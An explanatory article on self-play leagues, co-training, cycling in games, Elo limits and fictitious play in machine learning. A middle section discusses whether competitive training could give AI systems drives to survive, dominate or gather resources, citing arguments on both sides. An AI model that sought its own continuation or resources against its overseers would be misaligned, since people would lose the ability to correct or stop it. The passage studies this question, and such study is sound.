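# Self-play leagues and co-training as competition among model variants

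## What does it mean for models to compete during training?

In competitive training, a machine-learning model improves by playing against other models instead of working through a fixed task. Its opponents are usually copies of itself, older versions, or rivals that developers train for the purpose. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the simplest version to Arthur Samuel, who wrote checkers programs in the 1950s and 1960s, and lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the later successes. The most elaborate designs use a league, a set of learning models and frozen copies of them, with rules for matching opponents. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019.

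This looks much like evolution, where organisms also succeed or fail against rivals that keep changing. The degree of similarity matters because one common argument for expecting AI systems to lack a drive to survive or dominate is that they have never been through such a contest.

### From a fixed task to a moving opponent

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, which textbooks write together as $\theta$. In ordinary training, developers pick a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network does on some task, such as labelling photographs. Gradient descent then works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and makes it:

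$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands or millions of times on one set of weights, hence the name single-trajectory training. $L$ does not depend on any other model. If the loss falls, the network has got better at the task, at least as $L$ measures it.

Now change one thing. Let the score come from a game against a second model with weights $\phi$, and let the second model learn too. Write $u(\theta, \phi)$ for the first model's average score against the second, in a game where both players have the same options:

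$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \nabla_\theta u(\theta_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \eta \nabla_\phi u(\phi_t, \theta_t)$$

The sign has flipped only because we are maximizing a score instead of minimizing a loss. Each step is otherwise the same kind as before, but every change in $\phi$ also changes which direction improves $\theta$. This is an example of co-training, in which two or more models or roles train together and each one's objective depends on the others. In self-play, the opponent is a current or past version of the model itself.

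### Three variants playing rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show the game theory in full. Suppose a developer has three variants of one network. The first always plays rock, the second paper, and the third scissors. Each variant has a policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, which in practice is usually a neural network. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is zero-sum because the two players' scores always add up to zero.

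The payoff matrix lists how each variant in the left-hand column does against each variant along the top:

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

No ranking of the three is possible. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, which makes this a non-transitive cycle.

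A player can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives each option a probability, such as 50% for rock, 30% for paper and 20% for scissors. One network could do this, or before each game the developer could use the same probabilities to pick one of the three variants that each play only one move. An opponent who sees only the moves could not tell the difference. Game theorists call a probability distribution over stored policies a meta-strategy.

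The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Rock then averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the best response is to always play paper.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and possibly randomised, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors there is exactly one, with both players choosing each move a third of the time. The proof takes a few lines. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, then the three possible replies earn:

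- rock: $s - p$
- paper: $r - s$
- scissors: $p - r$

These three numbers add up to zero, so the largest is never negative. It is zero only when all three are, which requires $r = p = s = 1/3$. Any other mixture gives some reply a positive score.

That largest number is the mixture's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against it. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability for two-player zero-sum games as the best-responding opponent's payoff minus what that opponent would get at equilibrium. The equilibrium payoff here is zero, so the 50/30/20 mixture has an exploitability of 0.3, and a variant that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

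A policy can score well against some opponents and still be highly exploitable. The 50/30/20 mixture wins an average of 0.1 a game against the rock variant and 0.2 against the scissors variant, but loses 0.3 against the paper variant. A developer who tested it only against rock and scissors would miss this weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for measuring exploitability, since tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws. No opponent can beat the equilibrium policy on average, though in this game it doesn't beat any opponent on average either.

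In large games, the exact figure can't be computed in practice, because finding a true best response means searching the whole tree of possible positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore used search and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train an opponent that approximates the best response. Any winnings by this opponent show that the policy has a weakness. If it wins nothing, the policy may be sound, or the opponent may have failed to find a weakness.

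### Three kinds of competition that come apart

People discussing competition in training tend to conflate an opponent that changes, a stored population of opponents, and the copying of winners. A training design can have any one of these without the other two.

When the opponent changes during training, the reward for each move can change too. Against a frozen variant that always plays rock, paper earns +1, rock 0 and scissors −1 throughout training, so the learner converges on paper. This is ordinary single-trajectory training on a fixed task that happens to be a game. If the opponent also learns and switches to paper, then paper earns 0, rock −1 and scissors +1, and the policy the learner has just acquired is no longer the best one.

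In self-play on a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy's average score against an exact copy of itself is always zero, however strong the policy is, because whatever one side wins the other loses. Training still works because some moves do better than others against the current copy, and the update can favour those moves. But developers can't use the average result to measure progress, so they need another measure.

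To build a stored population, developers save snapshots (frozen copies of the weights) during training and bring them back as opponents. Zhang and colleagues' survey represents how opponents are chosen as a row of probabilities. In the plainest self-play, policy $i$ trains against policy $i-1$ with probability 1. In fictitious self-play, it trains against each of its $i-1$ predecessors with equal probability. Storing snapshots does not by itself make the opposition change during training, though. If a developer saves ten snapshots once and draws from them with fixed probabilities, they amount to a single mixed strategy, and a model that trains against them again has a fixed objective.

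Under a rule that copies winners, successful variants leave more copies of themselves than unsuccessful ones, which biologists call differential reproduction. Population-based training does this by running many networks side by side and periodically overwriting the weak ones with the weights of the strong ones. It doesn't require a game, so a developer can use it on networks that label photographs and never interact with each other.

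AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has the changing opponent and neither of the other two. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random weights and had one network, together with a search procedure, choose the moves for both sides. After each game they adjusted the weights to reduce this loss:

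$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the actual result $z$ (−1, 0 or +1) with the result $v$ that the network predicted. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ produced by the look-ahead search. The third keeps the weights small. The formula stays fixed, as in ordinary training, but $z$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ come from games that the latest version of the network has just played against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

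*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a queue of recent self-play games from which the network learns, with new games coming in and old ones dropping out. The queue holds only records of games, so the current network may learn from a game it played some hours ago with older weights, but it never has to play against those weights.

The same network plays both White and Black, so when White wins, there is no separate winning variant to copy. The losing side's moves feed into the same update as the winning side's.

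The predecessor program, AlphaGo Zero, is harder to classify. According to Silver and colleagues, the best player so far generated the training games, and a newly trained player replaced it only after beating it by a margin of 55%. Variants therefore competed to decide which one carried on, but there was only one position to fill, and winning did not produce extra copies. AlphaZero had no such contest and continually updated one network. It won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The two programs differed in other ways too, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the contest, but it shows that a single network can become very strong without one.

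AlphaZero's average score against itself could not show its strength or its weaknesses, so the evidence had to come from outside opponents. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Although AlphaZero was superhuman, an opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent.

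### The terms from biology

Frequency-dependent selection occurs when a type's success depends on which other types are present and how common they are, and that success changes the type's share of the population. In a population of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1, paper averages +0.3 a game. If rock and scissors swap shares, paper averages −0.3. Paper's payoff therefore depends on frequency, but selection occurs only if some rule gives high scorers more copies.

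In Red Queen dynamics, rivals continually adapt to one another, which may or may not bring lasting improvement. The biologist Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place.

### The claim that AI never went through this

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the optimistic argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, goals that are built into the nervous system as instincts. Intelligence also helped primates gain social dominance, so people have come to equate it with the urge to dominate. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

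Eric Drexler makes a more detailed version of the case in *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026. He accepts that selection happens in machine learning, but says that it acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that it favours good performance on tasks rather than the persistence of individual systems. He applies this to game-playing systems, arguing that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. His claim concerns what emerges by default, and he allows that a system could still pick up self-preserving behaviour, for instance from the human writing in its training data or from design choices that give it lasting goals.

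Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) supports the same premise with a different argument. In his account, evolution ran an enormous number of short-lived learners, discarded nearly everything each had learned, and kept slight changes to the genome, whereas AI developers put most of their computing power into training one big model. Pope was arguing against a forecast of sudden jumps in capability, so his essay is much more relevant to how training works than to what drives it might produce.

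The claim has two parts, a premise that AI systems have not been through natural selection and an inference that they will therefore lack the drives it produced. Critics dispute both. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, describe critics, including Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, who reject the inference because staying in existence and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them without any evolutionary history. Dan Hendrycks disputes the premise, arguing that AI development in a competitive economy will meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. A 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, publicised by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, holds that AI systems may soon meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. Boudry and Friederich think that selection under human control is closer to dog breeding,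 where the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. In *What Does AI Want?*, a reply to the 2026 paper, Boudry adds that genes' future numbers depend on deception, whereas a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend at all on whether it deceives anyone.

Self-play leagues may be an exception to the premise. How well a model does in a league depends on which rivals are present, and those rivals keep adapting. Some related designs also copy the winners.

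## Why can self-play go round in circles?

A model that keeps adapting to its rivals doesn't necessarily improve. Suppose a developer trains a network on rock-paper-scissors by plain self-play, and each round of training finds the best response to the previous version. A network that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats the one before it, yet after three rounds the developer has the original network again, which can't happen in ordinary training on a fixed loss.

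### Why a fixed loss rules out cycles

If the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, training turns into a smooth path through the space of weights, which mathematicians call gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

By the chain rule, the loss changes along this path at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

A square is never negative, so the loss keeps falling unless the gradient is zero, in which case training stops. The weights can't circle back to an earlier position, because the loss would have to rise to its earlier value.

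Real training takes finite steps and usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the loss can rise for a while. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce that problem. But in games, training can go round in circles even with infinitely small steps and an exact gradient.

### Two learners and the payoff $xy$

Suppose one player controls a number $x$ and another controls a number $y$. The first wants to lower the product $xy$ and the second wants to raise it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because when either number is zero the product is zero whatever the other player does. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if both players follow their own gradients,

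$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = 2x(-y) + 2y(x) = 0$$

The pair therefore circles the equilibrium forever without getting closer. Each player follows the correct gradient for its own goal, but there is no single function that both are lowering, so the argument about a fixed loss doesn't apply.

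With finite steps it gets worse. If both players step at the same time, $x$ becomes $x - \eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y + \eta x$. When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. Over 100 steps it grows by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$, so the distance grows by the square root of that, about 1.64, while the pair goes round a little more than one and a half times. With a step size of 0.01, going equally far round takes 1,000 steps, and the distance grows by only about 5%. Smaller steps therefore slow the outward drift, but the pair still circles.

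*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) extends this to players who each control a list of numbers, and explains the rotation by a conserved quantity, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Not every zero-sum game produces this rotation. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) gives an example in which the two players' updates together are descent on a single function, $x^2 - y^2$, so the argument about fixed losses applies again.

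The $xy$ game has two learners with opposite goals, whereas plain self-play has one network. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a disc game that shows the same rotation with only one learner. A policy is a point $v = (v_1, v_2)$ on a disc, and its score against a policy $w$ is $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$. If the opponent is a copy of the learner, the learner's gradient is $(v_2, -v_1)$, which points along a circle.

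Suppose the network starts at $(1, 0)$. A quarter of the way round, at $(0, -1)$, it beats its starting version by 1. It draws with that version halfway round and loses to it by 1 three-quarters of the way round. Throughout, it beats its most recent version, so a developer who tested each snapshot only against the one before would see uninterrupted progress.

### Populations that chase each other

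A population that copies its winners can circle too. The replicator equation, the standard mathematical model of natural selection among competing types, makes each type's share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors players. Their average payoffs, as before, are $s - p$, $r - s$ and $p - r$. The population average is zero, because one player's win is another's loss, so

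$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(s - p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(r - s), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = s(p - r)$$

Divide each equation by its own share and add the three together:

$$\frac{1}{r}\frac{dr}{dt} + \frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} + \frac{1}{s}\frac{ds}{dt} = (s - p) + (r - s) + (p - r) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of $\log(rps)$, so the product $rps$ never changes. The product is largest, at 1/27, when all three shares are a third. Any smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around that point, and the population follows its loop forever.

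In a population that starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the product of the three shares is 0.03. Paper spreads first because rock is so common. As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to spread, and then rock does again. Each share swings between about 18% and 52%, and the swings never shrink or grow. Selection is working throughout, since the types that score above average always gain share, but the population returns to its starting mix after each full cycle.

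The equation treats shares as continuous, but real populations have a whole number of members. If the population starts at 98% rock, 1% paper and 1% scissors, each share falls to about 0.04% at its lowest point, which would be no copies in a league of 100 models. Scissors reaches its low point first, and once it has disappeared, nothing beats paper, so paper takes over.

### How general is the cycling?

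Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that many learning rules circle in many zero-sum games. They studied a family called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each player $i$ keeps a running total $y_i$ of what each option would have earned so far, and plays the mixed strategy

$$x_i = \arg\max_{x} \{ \langle y_i, x \rangle - h_i(x) \}$$

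The term $\langle y_i, x \rangle$ favours options with high totals, and the penalty $h_i$ stops the player from committing too heavily to one of them. With an entropy penalty, the players' probabilities follow the replicator equation, so a single learner adjusting its move probabilities can behave just like a population of copies. Other penalties give other familiar rules, including forms of gradient descent.

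Their main theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use every option, as in rock-paper-scissors. From all starting points except a set with zero volume, play returns as close as you like to where it began, infinitely many times. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof relies on two properties of the system. First, a player's payoffs for its options depend on what the opponent does and not on its own probabilities. So if we track the differences between running totals, a cloud of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves and can't collapse onto an equilibrium. Second, a conserved quantity keeps the paths from running off to infinity. For rock-paper-scissors with the entropy penalty, this quantity amounts to the product of the two players' six probabilities, the two-player version of $rps$. By a theorem that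 Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, a system with both properties must keep returning.

The strict conditions are that time is continuous, each player learns what every option would have earned, and players adjust probabilities directly instead of through a neural network's weights. If some options appear in no equilibrium, their probabilities fade to zero and play circles among the rest. Play settles down only if the game has a unique equilibrium with no randomising.

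These learners do very well by another common standard, regret, which is the gap between a player's average score and what its best fixed strategy would have earned against the same opposition. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, whatever the opponent does. So a learner can have almost no regret and still never settle. Its average play over time approaches equilibrium in these games even though its current play doesn't, and several remedies for cycling rely on this.

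### Separating skill from cycles

Most games are neither pure rock-paper-scissors nor pure contests of skill. Balduzzi and colleagues give a way to separate the two. Write $\phi(v, w)$ for policy $v$'s score against $w$, with positive numbers for wins. A game is transitive if every policy has a rating $f$ and the score is just the difference:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a transitive game, raising a policy's rating helps it against every opponent. A game is cyclic if every policy's average score over all opponents is zero, so any policy that beats some opponents must lose to others.

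Every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let $f(v)$ be policy $v$'s average score against all policies. In the transitive game, $v$ scores $f(v) - f(w)$ against $w$. Since $f$ averages zero over all policies, subtracting these scores from the original ones leaves each policy with an average of $f(v) - f(v) = 0$, so the remainder is cyclic.

Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players, assume that a single number per player is enough. The model predicts that $v$ beats $w$ with probability

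$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_v - R_w)/400}}$$

Suppose model A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts a 50% win rate for every match, although every match is one-sided. No other set of ratings would fit all three results. A 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 382 points, so A should be about 382 points above B and 763 above C, but A usually loses to C. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) states that Elo has no predictive power in games like this.

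The ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool. If the developer adds an exact copy of B, A's overall win rate rises from 50% to 63% and C's falls to 37%, though none of the models has changed. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates an alternative, which rates each option by how well it does against a Nash equilibrium. Under this method, every move in rock-paper-scissors gets a rating of zero, even after someone adds a second rock.

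A game can have a cyclic part without containing an actual cycle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 80% of the time, so A is the best of the three. If we score each match as the win rate minus one half, and count each model as drawing with itself, the average scores are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The transitive part is the difference between two models' averages, which gives A a margin of 0.4 over C, or a 90% win rate. The actual margin is 0.3. The remainder is a small rock-paper-scissors pattern in which C has an edge of 0.1 over A. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are "transitive, not additive", which fits this example. A large cyclic part therefore isn't enough to show that self-play will go round in circles.

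Self-play has an advantage when skill mostly decides who wins. Under the Elo model, a learner 800 points above a fixed opponent already wins 99% of the time, and an extra rating point raises its win rate only about 1/25 as much as it would against an equal opponent. An opponent that improves with the learner keeps the training signal strong. But Balduzzi and colleagues point out that plain self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

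They tested what happens when the assumption fails. In Colonel Blotto, one of their two test games, each player divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. They compared self-play with three methods that train against a stored population, and self-play's final policy did worst in both games. When they kept every policy that self-play had produced, the full set still did worst in the other game, Differentiable Lotto, though by less. In Blotto, it slightly beat two of the three population methods. This suggests that, at least in Blotto, self-play had found useful policies during training but didn't retain them.

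### Do real games look like spinning tops?

Self-play worked surprisingly well in chess and Go, given how easy it is to construct cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation based on the shape of the games people enjoy. They arrange a game's policies by skill from bottom to top, with the width at each height showing how much rock-paper-scissors there is among policies of similar skill. They claim that the result looks like a spinning top, with few ways to play superbly, few ways to lose to everybody, and a huge number of mediocre styles that beat one another in circles.

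Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long cycles exist in many of these games. In Go, for example, each policy in a set could have its own ID number, and a shared table could list which policy should beat which. Two policies would encode their numbers in their opening moves and read each other's, and the one listed as the loser would then lose on purpose. On a full-size board, each player has room to send about 1,000 bits, enough for a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. No sensible training run would produce such players, so the proof is little help in estimating how often a learner would meet a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

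For that they turned to measurement. Even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ distinct policies, so they sampled roughly 1,000 per game. They used standard search programs at different strengths, ran each with many random seeds, and added some that tried to lose. After working out how every program did against every other, they sorted them by a method they call Nash clustering. It works like this:

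1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the whole table of results. The policies it uses form the top cluster.
2. Remove them, find an equilibrium among those that remain, and repeat until none are left.

A cluster's position measures its players' skill, and its size measures how much cycling there is among them. Rock, paper and scissors would form one cluster of three, whereas three players in a strict order of strength would each form their own cluster.

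All nine real games showed the shape, with the largest clusters at middling levels of play. Eight were small enough for this kind of sampling: 3×3 Hex, Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses. For the ninth, StarCraft II, the data came from 900 agents in AlphaStar's league. Blotto didn't fit the shape because its clusters kept growing as play got stronger.

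The list did not include chess or full-size Go, and the StarCraft result is weaker than it looks. AlphaStar's agents never tried to lose, so it was not obvious why the shape narrowed at the bottom. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the earliest agents only look like deliberate losers because DeepMind trained the later ones to beat them. They say the data shows the geometry of AlphaStar's training and not necessarily that of StarCraft.

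In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used over a billion records of online games between humans, objecting that policies generated by search programs may differ from human play even at the same strength. Their data still showed the spinning-top shape, with the most cycling at middle ratings and less at higher and lower ones. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

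Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles keep players stuck, because cycling peaks at the ratings most players have, between about 1300 and 1700. This overlap is weak evidence, since rating systems of this kind typically start newcomers at a fixed number, which would cluster players in the middle anyway.

### Why plain self-play worked in chess and Go

If a game has the spinning-top shape, a learner that starts near the wide middle should need many different opponents to avoid circling, and one that starts higher up should need fewer. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their tables of results. They started with a population of the weakest policies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a new one that beat the current population on average. Small populations went round in circles in every real game, but once the population passed a critical size, it climbed to the best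 policies in almost every experiment. No population was large enough to do this in the disc game, while a single policy was enough in a game that followed the Elo model exactly.

Plain self-play is also a population of one, but it may not fail at 3×3 Go as the learner did here, because the experiment was deliberately made difficult. It began with the worst policies available, and each replacement was the weakest that would still win on average.

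AlphaZero had a much better start because, even with random weights, its look-ahead search made the policy that played stronger than the raw network. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, a well-chosen network design and imitation of human players all place a learner higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles. There, a version that beats its predecessor will usually beat the older ones too, and self-play keeps supplying opponents of the right strength.

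I think this explanation is plausible but not established. Czarnecki and colleagues assumed that the spinning-top hypothesis was true, then used how elaborate each famous system's training method was to estimate how high that system started.

The fact that chess and Go systems succeeded with simple methods therefore isn't independent evidence for it. Timbers and colleagues also showed, by training an opponent against AlphaZero, that self-play had not removed every weakness.

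The rules of chess and Go also help. Players take turns and see the whole board, so some policy is optimal without randomising. Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker and StarCraft. Czarnecki and colleagues found that even Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck, seems to have a shape like Blotto's, with no narrow top.

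Researchers who evolved competing populations of programs had the same problem well before deep learning. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that these populations cycled and lost traits that later became useful again, so the researchers kept archives of old strategies.

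## How does training against past opponents break the circle?

In plain self-play, a network only has to beat its latest version, so it can lose the ability to beat older ones. One remedy is to train it against its whole history. The basic procedure, fictitious play, is much older than modern neural networks. George W. Brown described it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and published it in 1951 as a way to calculate the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Each player repeats three steps:

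1. Count how often the opponent has played each move so far.
2. Play the best response to those frequencies, as if the opponent were drawing its moves at random from its own record.
3. Add the new moves to the record.

### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in favour of rock, then paper. They then always make the same move, so one record is enough for both.

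| Round | Move | Rock, paper, scissors played so far | What each would have earned against that record | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.33 |
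| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 0.20 |

Rock continues until round 16, followed by nine rounds of paper and eleven of scissors. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the general pattern, in which every run is two rounds longer than the one before. The moves never stop cycling, but their shares of the record even out. After $9k^2$ rounds, the record contains $3k^2 - 2k$ rocks, $3k^2$ papers and $3k^2 + 2k$ scissors. With $k = 10$, those counts are 280, 300 and 320 after 900 rounds.

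If a player drew its moves at random from this record, a best-responding opponent would win only 0.022 a game on average. The players' actual moves, however, are as exploitable as before. The players chose scissors in each of the last 59 rounds, so an opponent could have won all 59 by playing rock. A developer who uses fictitious play therefore has to keep the average policy, not the latest one.

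The average settles because each new move counts for less. If $\bar{x}_t$ is the average after $t$ rounds and $b_{t+1}$ is the best response to it, then

$$\bar{x}_{t+1} = \bar{x}_t + \alpha_t\,(b_{t+1} - \bar{x}_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{t+1}$$

If we set $\alpha_t = 1$ instead, the new best response completely replaces the average, and we get the plain self-play that cycled from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

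### Robinson's theorem

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the averages work in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Let $V(t)$ be the most that any single option would have earned the first player against the second player's record. Let $U(t)$ be the least to which any single option of the second player would have held the first player's record. The game's value $v$, which is the first player's average score at equilibrium, always lies between the two:

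$$\frac{U(t)}{t} \le v \le \frac{V(t)}{t}$$

Both bounds converge to $v$ by Robinson's theorem. The players can check their progress along the way by computing the distance between the bounds, which is the sum of what best responders could gain against the two averages.

Her proof works by induction on the size of the game. When each player has only one option, the gap $V - U$ is always zero. For a larger game, she divides play into windows of $t^*$ rounds. If every option is a best response at some point in a window, the running totals can't be far apart at its end, because each changes by at most $a$ per round, where $a$ is the largest payoff. The gap at the end of that window is at most $4at^*$, however long play has lasted.

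If some option is never a best response in the window, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it. The theorem already holds for smaller games, so for any small $\varepsilon$, the gap grows by less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon t^*$ over the window if the window is long enough. Combining the windows gives a gap below $4at^* + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon t$, which is less than $\varepsilon t$ once $t$ is large enough.

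Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that Brown had the players update in turn, while later authors usually have them update simultaneously, as in the table. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

### Shapley's counterexample

Outside zero-sum games, the averages can cycle too. Lloyd Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave an example with three options per player, which *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes as a variation on rock-paper-scissors. In a simple version, a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0. The equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time. But losing is now no worse than tying, so the best response is whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move.

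Suppose one player starts with rock and the other with paper, and each sticks with its current move when there is a tie for best response. The first player switches after one round, the second after two more, and the following stretches between switches last 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. From the fifth stretch on, the lengths obey

$$L_k = L_{k-1} + L_{k-3} + 3$$

so each stretch ends up about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest stretch always makes up roughly a third of the whole record, and each move's share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the runs grow by only two rounds at a time, so the latest one becomes a negligible part of the record.

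Robinson's argument fails for Shapley's game because no single value lies between the two players' totals. The cycle avoids ties, so both players can do better than at equilibrium, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Each player's overall win rate stays between about 41% and 59%, compared with 33% at equilibrium.

The same problem occurs in other games. Krishna and Sjöström proved in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* that, outside zero-sum games, fictitious play generally can't converge by cycling to an equilibrium where both players mix more than two options. A long memory can even be a handicap. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young describe games in which players do well by matching each other but never coordinate under fictitious play. Rules that eventually forget the past and include a little randomness do lead players to coordinate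 in the long run.

### How fast do the averages settle?

In the rock-paper-scissors example, exploitability after $t = 9k^2$ rounds is $2/(9k) = 2/(3\sqrt{t})$, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast, at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, in every two-player zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guarantees only a rate of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ for players with $m$ and $n$ options. With ten options each, a tenfold improvement could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds.

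Karlin's conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan found the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it needed an adversary to break ties in the most harmful way. Wang found one that doesn't, a ten-option game that has no ties after the first round and in which fictitious play converges at only $t^{-1/3}$. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play in each copy undoes progress made in the others.

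Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every rate $t^{-1/k}$, using games with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ options per player. With 20 options, a tenfold improvement can take 10,000 times as many rounds, and with 76 it can take 100 million times as many. They also checked the construction with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

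All these slow games are artificial, and nobody has shown that popular games behave like them. The $t^{-1/2}$ rate holds for some families of games, including generalised rock-paper-scissors under certain starting and tie-breaking rules. An idealised continuous-time version converges faster, at a rate of $1/t$, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). But even at $t^{-1/2}$, training a neural network to find a best response in every round takes a lot of computation, so developers need an approximation that takes less.

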